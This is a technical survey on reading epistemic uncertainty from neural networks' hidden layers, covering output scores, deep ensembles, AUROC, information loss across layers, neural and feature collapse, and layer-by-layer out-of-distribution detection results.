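# Reading epistemic uncertainty from a neural network's hidden layers

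## What epistemic uncertainty is and where in a network it can be read

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from what the model has not learned and could be reduced with more data or a better model. Neural networks often express it badly. A network trained only on photographs of cats and dogs can only answer "cat" or "dog", and it may well label a photograph of a mouse "cat" with a probability close to 1. The user cannot tell from that output that the training set contained no mice.

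*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) uses this case to illustrate a possible remedy. Each layer of a network turns the image into a new list of numbers. In the paper's illustration, the lists for the mouse and for a cat still differ widely in the middle of the network but nearly coincide just before the output (researchers call this feature collapse). A monitor attached to the middle layer could flag the mouse without retraining the network or running it more than once. How closely real networks follow this pattern depends on the architecture, the training and the kind of unfamiliar input.

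### Two kinds of uncertainty

The classifier's uncertainty about the mouse is epistemic, since training it on a few hundred labelled photographs of mice, with "mouse" added as a third answer, would remove most of it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. Jimenez and Katzfuss give the example of a scale that is accurate to 0.5 g. Repeated weighings can establish the size of the error, but each new reading is still accurate only to within 0.5 g. The equivalent for the image classifier is a photograph so blurred that careful annotators would split evenly between "cat" and "dog".

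*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty together, offers a useful test for distinguishing them. If someone knew the exact probability of each label for a given input, no epistemic uncertainty would remain for that input, even if two labels each had a probability of 50%. Any remaining uncertainty would be aleatoric.

The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the set-up. A second, sharper photograph of the same animal would settle the blurred case, so aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of measurements and class of models. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with two classes that overlap on one feature and separate once a second is added. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) treats the split as a modelling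 convention and not as a property of the data.

Researchers also disagree about what to compute. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) found that they had used the term "epistemic uncertainty" for at least three quantities: how rare an input's representation is, how much information a new label would give about the model's parameters, and how much predictions vary. Hidden-layer scores mostly measure the first quantity and ensembles the other two, so a hidden-layer score and an ensemble can disagree even when neither has failed.

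Most experiments in this field test a score on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning inputs from a different source than the training data. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and lorries, is often tested on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Detecting OOD data is related to estimating epistemic uncertainty but is not the same task, because a model can still be right about an input from a new source.

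### Three reading points

A classifier with L hidden layers computes

f(x) = g(h_L(… h₂(h₁(x)) …)).

The first layer h₁ takes the input x, each later layer takes the previous layer's output, and the output layer g turns the last hidden layer's output into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A layer's representation of an input is the vector of activations it produces for that input.

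Uncertainty can be read at three points along this path:

- an intermediate layer, which is any hidden layer before the last one;
- the last hidden layer, also called the penultimate layer, whose activations feed the output layer directly;
- the output, meaning the probabilities or the logits from which they come.

Language models have the same three points under other names. In Liang and colleagues' description, an embedding step turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a stack of blocks updates the vectors in sequence, and a final matrix and a softmax turn the last vector into probabilities for the next token. The vector after each block is a hidden state. They add two more places to look, which are the separate updates that components add to the hidden state and the spread of meanings across several sampled answers.

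Papers on "hidden" uncertainty often conflate the claim that hidden layers carry a better signal than the output with the claim that intermediate layers carry a better signal than the last hidden layer. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second. Many successful methods read only the last hidden layer, so their success does not show whether an earlier layer would have worked better.

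The evidence for the second claim is mixed. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) scored each layer of several large pretrained vision models separately. Most models detected OOD images best at the final layer, and any gains from a single intermediate layer were small and inconsistent. Averaging the scores of a few well-chosen layers did help, especially in CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions. The method probably underestimates the early layers, because it passed every intermediate representation through the network's output head, which was trained only on the final layer's representations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also found that results depend on the scoring method. Adding intermediate layers to the final one improved two detectors but sometimes worsened a third.

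The layer labels in papers can also be misleading. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* (Postels, Blum and colleagues, 2020) compares four depths of an 18-layer image network. The deepest, labelled "layer 34", has only ten dimensions, and the network sorts images into ten classes, so this layer is almost certainly the logits. Comparing it with the earlier layers is relevant to the first claim but provides little evidence about the second.

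### Output scores and why they fail far from the data

An output score uses only the probabilities or logits. If zₖ is the logit for class k, softmax gives the probability

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the pₖ. A low maximum signals uncertainty. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced it as a baseline, and it remains the standard one. Predictive entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, uses the whole distribution. With base-2 logarithms, a prediction of 50% cat and 50% dog has an entropy of 1 bit, and one of 97% and 3% has about 0.19 bits.

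Entropy has two weaknesses as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The first is that it doesn't distinguish between sources of uncertainty, since a value of 1 bit may come from a blurred image of a cat or from an unfamiliar animal. The second is worse in practice, because entropy can be low exactly where the user needs a warning, as with the mouse. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warned that people often misread softmax outputs as the model's confidence, and illustrated this with a point far from the training data that a classifier assigns to one class with probability 1.

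Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such predictions are systematic in networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear, up to a constant, within each. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, multiplying an input x by a growing factor α eventually moves the point αx into a region it never leaves. Within that region, every logit changes linearly with α, and so do the gaps between logits. Softmax depends only on those gaps. Unless two classes have identical slopes in that region, one class's lead grows without limit for almost every x, and its probability tends to 1.

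For example, if there are two classes and the gap between their logits is 0.5α, the predicted class has a probability of 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. Overconfident outputs are often softened by dividing all logits by a constant "temperature", but the probability still approaches 100% as α grows, only more slowly.

The same reasoning suggests why a hidden layer might indicate epistemic uncertainty better than the softmax output. The layer's activations also grow in proportion to α in the outer region, unless they are constant there, so their distance from the training data's activations keeps growing even as the largest softmax probability levels off just below 1.

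The theorem assumes unbounded inputs, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues tested how much protection this limit gives. They scaled up random noise, by a median factor of 8.1, until a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, and then forced the pixel values back into the permitted range. Confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of the resulting images. Overconfidence was milder on ordinary inputs, with mean confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on house numbers and 83% on smoothed noise.

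### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Two methods that need more computation are the usual standards of comparison. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several copies of a network (five by default) from different random starting weights and averaged their probabilities. The training data constrain the copies where data exist, but the copies can differ elsewhere, so their disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty.

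The standard way to isolate epistemic uncertainty in classification is to subtract the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions from the entropy of their averaged prediction. Suppose two members both assign a blurred photograph 50% to cat and 50% to dog. The averaged prediction and each member's prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the difference is 0 and all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If the photograph instead shows a mouse, and one member assigns 100% to cat and the other 100% to dog, the averaged prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit but each member's prediction has 0, so the full bit counts as epistemic.

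Regression networks predict a quantity and have no softmax, so each member outputs a mean and a variance instead. The average of the variances estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means estimates the epistemic part. If three members predict means of 10, 12 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the aleatoric part is 1 and the epistemic part is about 2.7.

Gal and Ghahramani proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. Leaving it on at prediction time and running the same input many times gives a spread of answers, which is used in place of the spread across an ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, because the networks produced by dropping units are all similar variants of one solution. They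 call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, though an ensemble of five takes five times as much computation as a single network.

Neither method supplies a ground truth. Ensemble members can all make the same mistake about the mouse, and the difference of entropies is then zero. Bickford Smith and colleagues also show that this difference is only an estimate of how much the uncertainty would fall with more data, and that the estimate can be very inaccurate.

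### AUROC

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher estimated uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one.

Suppose four familiar images score 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and three unfamiliar ones score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. That makes twelve pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar image. The unfamiliar image scores higher in all but one of them (0.5 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. The AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

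A value near 0 is not the same as no signal. It means that the score separates the two groups almost perfectly and ranks them the wrong way round, with the unfamiliar inputs looking more typical than the familiar ones. Postels and colleagues obtained such values when they measured how unusual each image's activations were in a CIFAR-10 network:

| Unfamiliar images | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | "Layer 34" | Ensemble of ten |
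|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.736 | 0.723 |
| STL10 (other photographs of objects) | 0.790 | 0.871 | 0.651 | 0.806 |
| White noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.999 |

Reversing the sign of the score at layer 9 would raise the result for house numbers to 0.971, but lower the results for STL10 to 0.129 and for noise to 0. A user therefore cannot choose the right sign without knowing which kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

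AUROC measures only ranking. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got a mean confidence of 91%, which is absurd as a probability. The AUROC was still 0.90, because real digits generally scored even higher. A detector with a good AUROC can also raise too many false alarms to be useful. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises about fifty false alarms for each correct one. Many papers therefore also report the FPR@95, which is usually the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. With maximum softmax probability as the score, the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.83 on noise images but accepted 82% of them at that threshold.

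### The decisions in order

Someone who is considering a hidden-layer score has to settle several questions, and the earlier answers narrow the later ones.

1. What should the score catch? Inputs from an entirely new source, slightly degraded versions of familiar inputs, and the model's own errors call for different tests and may call for different layers.
2. How well do the cheap output scores already do on that task, and is an ensemble affordable? A hidden-layer score has to improve on the first or cost less than the second.
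3. Are the activations accessible, and is retraining possible? Retraining can make the last hidden layer more informative. Without it, the choice is among the layers as they stand, and a model available only through its outputs rules out the whole approach.
4. Which layer should the score read, given that examples of the unfamiliar inputs are usually missing when the choice has to be made?
5. What turns that layer's activations into a single number: a distance to the training data, an estimate of their density, or a small trained model (a probe)?
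6. Does a second or third layer add enough to justify the extra choices it brings?
7. Does the finished score work on unfamiliar data that played no part in the earlier decisions, and does it rise where the model's accuracy falls?

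## How a classifier loses information that its label does not need

Training rewards a cat-and-dog classifier only for telling cats from dogs. Features that distinguish a mouse from both, such as a long bare tail, don't lower the training loss, so later layers may discard them. An earlier layer may still contain these features, but a simple score may not detect them there.

### The data-processing argument

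Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so it can discard information about the input but cannot add any. This is the data-processing inequality. If a detector of unfamiliar inputs reads layer 5 of a network, attaching layer 5 to the front of it produces a new detector that reads layer 4 and gives identical scores. The best possible detector at layer 4 is therefore at least as good as the best possible detector at layer 5. Likewise, the best possible detector at the last hidden layer is at least as good as the best possible detector at the logits.

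Postels and colleagues state the argument in terms of the entropy of the input and of each layer's representation:

H(x) ≥ H(h₁(x)) ≥ H(h₂(h₁(x))) ≥ …

They infer that scores from early layers will be more conservative, flagging more new inputs as unfamiliar, and that scores from deeper layers will depend more on what the particular network has learned.

This chain of inequalities holds for discrete quantities. Postels and colleagues also apply it to differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous quantities, where it can fail because differential entropy depends on scale. For example, an activation spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a differential entropy of 0 bits. If a layer doubles the activation, it is spread evenly between 0 and 2 and its entropy rises to 1 bit, although doubling adds no information about the input. The detector argument does not rely on entropy, so this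 problem does not affect it.

Measuring how much information a real network loses is also difficult. Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, recall that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's well-known measurements of information in hidden layers depended heavily on the network's activation function, and also on how researchers sorted the activations into bins.

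The argument also requires that a "layer" include everything the network passes forward. Many image networks have residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. A reading taken inside the layer misses the input carried around it, so a later reading can contain more information. In a language model, each block lets a token's hidden state draw on the states of earlier tokens, so a single token's hidden state can gain information with depth even though the full set of hidden states cannot.

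### Usable information

An invertible layer loses no information, because its input can be recovered from its output, but it can still make an unfamiliar input much harder to detect. For example, a layer might divide one coordinate by 1,000 and leave the others unchanged. Multiplying by 1,000 would restore the coordinate exactly, but a detector that measures ordinary distances between activations will be almost insensitive to changes in it.

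Usable information, the part that a given kind of model, such as a linear probe, can extract, is what matters in practice. It can fall where the total information stays the same, and it can also rise with depth. Take two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and a label that depends on whether they have the same sign. No straight line separates the two labels, so a linear probe fails on the raw input. If a layer outputs only the product x₁x₂, a threshold at zero separates the labels, even though the layer no longer contains the individual coordinates.

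Real networks show the same effect. Rangamani and colleagues cite work by Alain and Bengio in which linear probes for the class became more accurate with depth. Postels and colleagues found that deeper layers gave better estimates of aleatoric uncertainty. They suggested that the network had filtered out irrelevant detail that makes densities hard to estimate.

In an example from Liang and colleagues, a small language model asked for an opinion spread its probability over many phrasings of one stance. Grouping the answers by meaning discarded the wording and gave a better measure of the model's uncertainty. On a mathematics question, however, grouping by meaning was misleading because the sampled answers agreed on a wrong result. The model appeared certain, although its hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty.

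The data-processing argument therefore guarantees an advantage for early layers only when an ideal method reads them. A real method can fall far short of that ideal, as the near-zero AUROC values for house numbers in the previous section show.

### Language models keep prompts distinct

In the strict sense, some networks lose very little information. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that standard decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, almost surely give any two different prompts different hidden states at the last token. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, random starting weights from a continuous distribution, a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, and smooth components, which excludes ReLU.

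The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final hidden states as a function of the model's weights. Because the model's components are real-analytic (locally equal to a convergent power series), this function is zero either for all weights or only on a set that a random draw of weights lands in with probability 0. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. It then shows that a gradient step cannot concentrate a continuous distribution of weights on that set, so training does not create collisions (different prompts with the same final hidden state) either. Someone could still create a collision deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

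Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts and found no two hidden states within 10⁻⁶ of each other, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart in the middle and 0.620 apart at the end. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, they reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from the hidden states at a single layer.

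The authors conclude that when a probe fails on such a model, the cause is not missing information. If late layers of these models have "lost" an input's unfamiliarity, they can only have lost usable information about it. The reconstruction algorithm can exploit tiny differences between hidden states because it reruns the model on candidate tokens until one matches. An uncertainty score has no candidates to check, and must be computed from one hidden state to estimate whether the prompt resembles the training data. The vector of an unfamiliar prompt may identify it uniquely and still lie among the vectors of familiar prompts.

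The growth in distance with depth is also weak evidence that later layers separate prompts better, because hidden states can have larger norms in deeper layers and the distances are not scaled for that. The theorem also does not cover the usual image classifiers, because a ReLU unit maps all negative inputs to zero. The paper leaves vision transformers as an open problem.

### A two-dimensional experiment

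Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the loss in a network small enough to plot. Their inputs are 2,000 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution with σ = 0.3. The label is the sign of the first coordinate and does not depend on the second. To add noise, they flipped each training label with probability 0.005, which changes about ten labels, and they left the test labels unflipped.

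The network has six layers with 8, 8, 4, 4, 4 and 4 units, residual connections and leaky ReLU activations, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero. The authors trained one copy normally and another with spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. They then made two altered versions of a test point, one changed in a way that matters for the class and the other moved along the irrelevant second coordinate. For each layer, they plotted the whole test set and the altered points on the first two principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most.

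In the normally trained network, the point with the altered second coordinate was separate from the test data in layer 1 but mixed in with it in later layers, so a detector using the late-layer plots would have classified it as familiar. With spectral normalization, the point remained distinguishable even in the last hidden layer. The authors conclude that early layers can help estimate epistemic uncertainty when the last layer no longer does.

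Separation in the plot is stronger evidence than overlap. Projecting activations onto two directions can shrink distances but never increase them, so a point that lies apart from the data in the plot also lies apart in the full layer. Points that overlap in the plot may still be separate in the later layers, which have four dimensions, two of which the plot leaves out. The plot uses the principal components with the highest variance among the plotted points, so it is likely to omit a direction that the network has squeezed but not eliminated.

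Even a real overlap would not prove that the network had destroyed the information. Leaky ReLU is invertible, and four units can hold two coordinates, so the later layers may only have shrunk the second coordinate, like the layer that divides by 1,000. The plots also provide no detection score, and one altered point in one small network cannot show how often the effect occurs. The experiment shows that an early layer can retain a difference that is hard to see later, but not that layer 1 of an image classifier gives a better uncertainty estimate, especially since an image has thousands of irrelevant directions and this experiment had only one, which the authors knew in advance.

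### Feature collapse and neural collapse

Like the mouse whose representation nearly coincides with a cat's, the altered point is an example of feature collapse. Researchers often discuss it together with neural collapse, a pattern in the representations of the training data. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described neural collapse in image classifiers whose training continued after they had stopped making errors on the training set. It has four parts:

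- The last-hidden-layer activations of each class shrink towards the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread as far apart in angle as possible. With ten classes, each pair ends up about 96 degrees apart.
- The output layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's decision comes to match a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest mean.

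A common measure of the first part is the share of the total variance that lies within classes:

within-class variance / total variance.

Suppose a layer has a single unit. Two cats produce activations of 0 and 4, and two dogs produce 6 and 10. The class means are 2 and 8, the within-class variance is 4 and the total variance is 13, so the ratio of within-class to total variance is 0.31. If a later layer moves the cats to 1.5 and 2.5 and the dogs to 7.5 and 8.5, the ratio drops to about 0.03.

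This calculation does not include the mouse, which is the main difference between neural collapse and feature collapse. If the later layer maps the mouse to 5, it is 3 units from both class means, while every training animal is within half a unit of its own class mean. The collapse has then made the mouse easier to detect. If the layer maps the mouse to 2.2, it is indistinguishable from a cat. The ratio is about 0.03 either way. Feature collapse can also happen without neural collapse, when a class remains widely spread and an unfamiliar input lands within it.

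Neural collapse is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a layer has become useless for detection. Some detectors even rely on it. Liu and Qin's method, for example, treats an input as unfamiliar if it departs from the collapsed pattern. Jimenez and Katzfuss, in their paper on probabilistic skip connections, still use the variance ratio as a proxy for feature collapse because it can be computed without examples of unfamiliar inputs.

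### Where neural collapse begins

Several studies have found that neural collapse often starts before the last hidden layer, so reading one layer earlier may not avoid it. Rangamani and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10. They counted a layer as collapsed when less than 20% of the variance was within classes, a looser standard than the near-total collapse that Papyan and colleagues described. In networks that collapsed at the last layer, they found that collapse began at an earlier layer and held in every layer after it. Classifying by the nearest class mean at that earlier layer was about as accurate as the full network.

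Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some collapse in most hidden layers of three networks. Almost all the reduction in within-class variation happened in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means kept growing through the full depth. The exception was CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, where within-class variation did not fall significantly during training. They used a different formula from the variance ratio, so the depths they report cannot be compared directly with the 0.2 threshold. They also measured only training images, so their results do not show how tightly new images of the same classes cluster.

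Collapse is usually partial. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that the deepest features typically vary less within each class than intermediate features do, but do not collapse completely. It attributes this to the deepest features' dependence on earlier layers in a real network, which idealized theories leave out by treating those features as free to take any value.

The training method also affects where collapse begins. In the skip-connection paper, Jimenez and Katzfuss trained a 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. With spectral normalization, the ratio stayed above 0.2 until the final layer. Without it, collapse began earlier, but classifying images by nearest class mean was already about as accurate in some of the layers before the collapse as in the final layer. This suggests that in those layers the classes are well separated and the images within each class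 still differ.

Regression networks have no classes, but they show a related pattern. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) found that activations in the later layers concentrate in as many directions as there are quantities to predict, which is one direction for a 34-layer network that estimates age from photographs of faces. In some networks, the share of the variance outside these leading directions became small several layers before the output. They conclude that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, is necessary for this pattern. An unfamiliar face that differs from the training faces only in directions where little variance remains would be hard to detect in such a layer, although Rangamani and Unal did not test unfamiliar inputs.

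The evidence that early layers escape collapse is indirect. In *Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions*, Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) built an uncertainty method whose mathematical guarantee requires the first layer to keep distinct inputs distinct. The method worked as well when they did not enforce this condition, so they inferred that the first layer rarely merges inputs in practice.

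### Networks trained on a single domain

Some theories treat the loss of irrelevant information as part of learning itself. In the information-bottleneck view, a good representation z keeps everything the input x reveals about the label y and as little else as possible. Training then resembles minimizing

I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and β sets how much the label counts.

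Benkert and colleagues use this view to argue that forcing a network to preserve distances between inputs helps learning when those distances relate to the label and hinders it otherwise. They tested this on CIFAR-100 by removing images from some classes. Spectral normalization improved accuracy when the imbalance was mild, or when they removed images at random from the whole dataset, but reduced it when the imbalance was severe. This fits their argument, although class imbalance is only a rough proxy for irrelevant information.

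*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) applies the same view to networks whose training images all come from one domain, such as chest X-rays. The paper divides an image into class features, which determine the diagnosis, and domain features, which mark it as an X-ray, and assumes the two are statistically independent. Every training image is an X-ray, so the domain features do not help predict the label, but keeping them increases I(x; z). A representation that minimizes the objective while retaining everything relevant to the label must therefore discard all information about the domain features. The paper compares this to a model that classifies the purple character Barney as a dinosaur because it ignores the colour.

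The theorem describes an ideal that real training may not reach. Ordinary training minimizes prediction error but does not explicitly penalize information about the input, and the language models that keep every prompt distinct retain far more information than the minimum. The theorem also does not establish how a network will behave on new data. If a feature such as colour never varies in the training set, its mutual information with the representation is zero over that set, whether or not the network would respond to the colour of a purple image.

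The experiments suggest that the classifier loses only part of the information about the domain. Yang and colleagues report that models trained on medical images had an FPR@95 of 53% on handwritten digits, so the detector accepted about half of the digits as familiar. That is a poor result for images that look nothing like medical scans. But a detector with no signal would have accepted 95% of them, so the representation must have kept some of that information.

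Yang and colleagues handle cases where only part of the information is lost with Fano's inequality, which links information to the lowest achievable error rate. If half the inputs are familiar and a detector is wrong on only 1% of all inputs, the representation must contain at least 0.92 of the 1 bit needed to tell the two groups apart. They also take poor detection as a sign that little information remains, but the inequality does not support this inference, because the information may be present in a form the detector cannot use.

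The comparison with pretrained networks is stronger evidence that training on the narrow domain matters. A network trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, and then trained further on single-domain datasets accepted 38.9% of images from other domains and 61.8% of images from unknown classes in the same domain. A detector that used a pretrained network's features without further training accepted only 0.9% of the images from other domains but 79.7% of those from unknown classes. The pretrained features were therefore better for detecting other domains but worse for detecting unknown classes within the same domain. However, the experiment compares different networks, so it does not show whether an earlier layer of the further-trained network would have kept the domain information.

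### Whether a harmless change should raise uncertainty

In the two-dimensional experiment, moving the point along the second coordinate never changes its correct label. A network that does not respond to the move still classifies the point correctly, and one could argue that its uncertainty need not be high. Postels and colleagues hold a version of this view. They expect high epistemic uncertainty only for unfamiliar inputs on which the model performs worse, and they warn that methods that force a network to stay sensitive to its input may detect OOD inputs well but estimate epistemic uncertainty poorly.

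Jimenez and Katzfuss acknowledge the tension and reply with the example of active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. A point far out along the second coordinate can be worth labelling even if the model's prediction is correct. The training data show that the first coordinate decides the label near the centre. They are equally consistent with a rule that reverses the label wherever the second coordinate exceeds 5. The experiment's designer knows that no such reversal exists, but the model has no data to rule it out, and a label from that region would provide some.

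The mouse is a more serious example of the same problem. The features that distinguish it from a cat were irrelevant to every label in the training set, but they became decisive when the classifier was given a photo of a mouse. We can't tell from the training labels alone which discarded features will be needed later.

This reply justifies detecting unfamiliar inputs, but not treating them all as likely errors. A cat on a purple sofa may be as rare in the training data as a mouse, and a monitor that sends both to a human reviewer wastes the reviewer's time on the cat. Someone who wants to catch wrong answers should therefore prefer a score that the sofa does not affect, though someone choosing images to label may accept a few purple sofas to find the mouse.

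## Which layers detect unfamiliar images best

How well an early layer detects unfamiliar images depends on the kind of image, how much it differs from the training data, and the network's architecture and training.

### Early measurements on small networks

In 2020, Postels and colleagues compared layers at different depths in two networks that are small by current standards. They trained a perceptron, in which each unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer, on MNIST (handwritten digits) or FashionMNIST (clothing in the same greyscale format). They trained a convolutional residual network on SVHN or CIFAR-10. At each depth they estimated the density of the training activations and treated a new image as uncertain if its activations fell where that density was low. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five training runs.

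| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Layer 1 | Layer 4 or 9 | Layer 7 or 19 | Layer 10 or 34 | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (perceptron) | FashionMNIST | 0.975 | 0.922 | 0.855 | 0.811 | 0.896 |
| MNIST (perceptron) | MNIST rotated 90° | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.950 | 0.935 | 0.965 |
| FashionMNIST (perceptron) | MNIST | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.962 |
| SVHN (residual) | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.934 | 0.907 | 0.976 |
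| SVHN (residual) | SVHN rotated 90° | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.689 | 0.918 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 (residual) | SVHN | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.091 | 0.736 | 0.723 |
| CIFAR-10 (residual) | CIFAR-10 rotated 90° | 0.553 | 0.517 | 0.543 | 0.757 | 0.824 |

The layer numbers count every operation, including normalization steps and ReLUs. Layer 10 of the perceptron is its last hidden layer. In the residual network, layers 9 and 19 end the first two residual blocks. According to the paper's appendix, layer 34 outputs the logits, so the residual-network rows do not include the last hidden layer.

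In the perceptron trained on digits, detection gets worse in deeper layers. Its AUROC on clothing falls from 0.975 at the first layer to 0.811 at the last hidden layer, which is worse than the ensemble. One might expect this if later layers drop information that the label does not need. A shirt fills much of the frame, while a digit is a thin stroke on an empty background, and the first layer's activations still reflect that difference. But the same architecture trained on clothing hardly declines, with an AUROC on digits of 0.985 at the first layer and 0.978 at the last hidden layer. How much detection worsens in late layers can therefore depend on the training data, even with the same architecture and scoring method.

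Rotation reverses the pattern in the residual network, where the AUROC on rotated house numbers is 0.615 at layer 1 and 0.918 at the logits. An early convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position, and a house number lying on its side contains much the same edges, corners and flat patches as an upright one. Deeper layers combine these features into larger shapes, for which orientation matters. Postels and colleagues regard the early layers' failure as expected, because low-level features are unlikely to represent a change to the whole image. In the perceptron, each first-layer unit receives the entire image, and the first layer detects rotated digits best.

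The first convolutional layer probably still contains information about the rotation, since its activations record where each edge lies, but the density estimate uses that information poorly. Postels and colleagues compressed the activations to 512 dimensions before fitting the estimate, and they note that this kind of compression discards structure specific to convolutional layers. A different score might detect the rotation at layer 1, but their results give no reason to expect that.

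### Why simple images can look too typical

The CIFAR-10 network still ranks house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images at layer 19. Only the logits rank them correctly, and they do no better than the ensemble, since the gap between the two AUROCs is smaller than the spread between trainings (about 0.05 for each). When the network is trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 images, layer 1 has an AUROC of 0.991. Both results make sense if the early-layer score mainly measures how busy an image is, with plainer images scoring as more familiar. House numbers have large smooth areas and few edges, so they would score as more familiar than photographs whichever dataset the network was trained on.

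A density can behave this way even when it is estimated perfectly. Suppose a layer has 100 units and its activations for training images follow a standard normal distribution. The log density at a point is then

log p = constant − r²/2,

where r is the distance from the centre. For training images, r² averages 100. Now suppose that simpler images produce activations with the same centre but half the standard deviation, so that r² averages 25. Their log density is higher by (100 − 25)/2 = 37.5 on average. Nearly every simple image gets a higher density than nearly every training image, and the AUROC is close to 0. The density is highest at the centre, but almost no training images lie there, because in 100 dimensions most of the volume is further out. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) credits Le Lan and Dinh with showing in 2021 that a perfect density estimate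 does not rule out such reversals.

Postels and colleagues connected their result to earlier work by Nalisnick and colleagues, who found the same reversal in generative models that estimate the density of images directly. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found that the preference for simple images is much broader. They built density estimates from six kinds of network and ranked the CIFAR-10 test images with each. For four of the networks, the rankings correlated at 0.58 to 0.90 with how well the images compress as JPEG files. DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, was the exception. Its ranking on CIFAR-10 barely correlated with those of most other models. Lu and colleagues suspect that enlarging the small CIFAR-10 images disrupted the ranking, since DINOv2 followed the general pattern on larger photographs.

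Training data alone does not explain the preference. Lu and colleagues trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities, on a single complex image. The model still ranked the test images much as the fully trained model did, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 at two points in training. Another model, iGPT, behaved the same way, but PixelCNN++ did not.

Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the reversal to spread, much as in the example with 100 units, because pixel values vary less in SVHN than in CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by adding faint noise to the SVHN images. The noise raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but Glow then ranked them as less typical than CIFAR-10 images. The spread of pixel values therefore cannot account for Glow's ranking, and Lu and colleagues consider the cause an open problem.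 Spread may still account for the hidden-layer result, because Postels and colleagues fitted mixtures of normal distributions, which respond directly to distance from the training activations.

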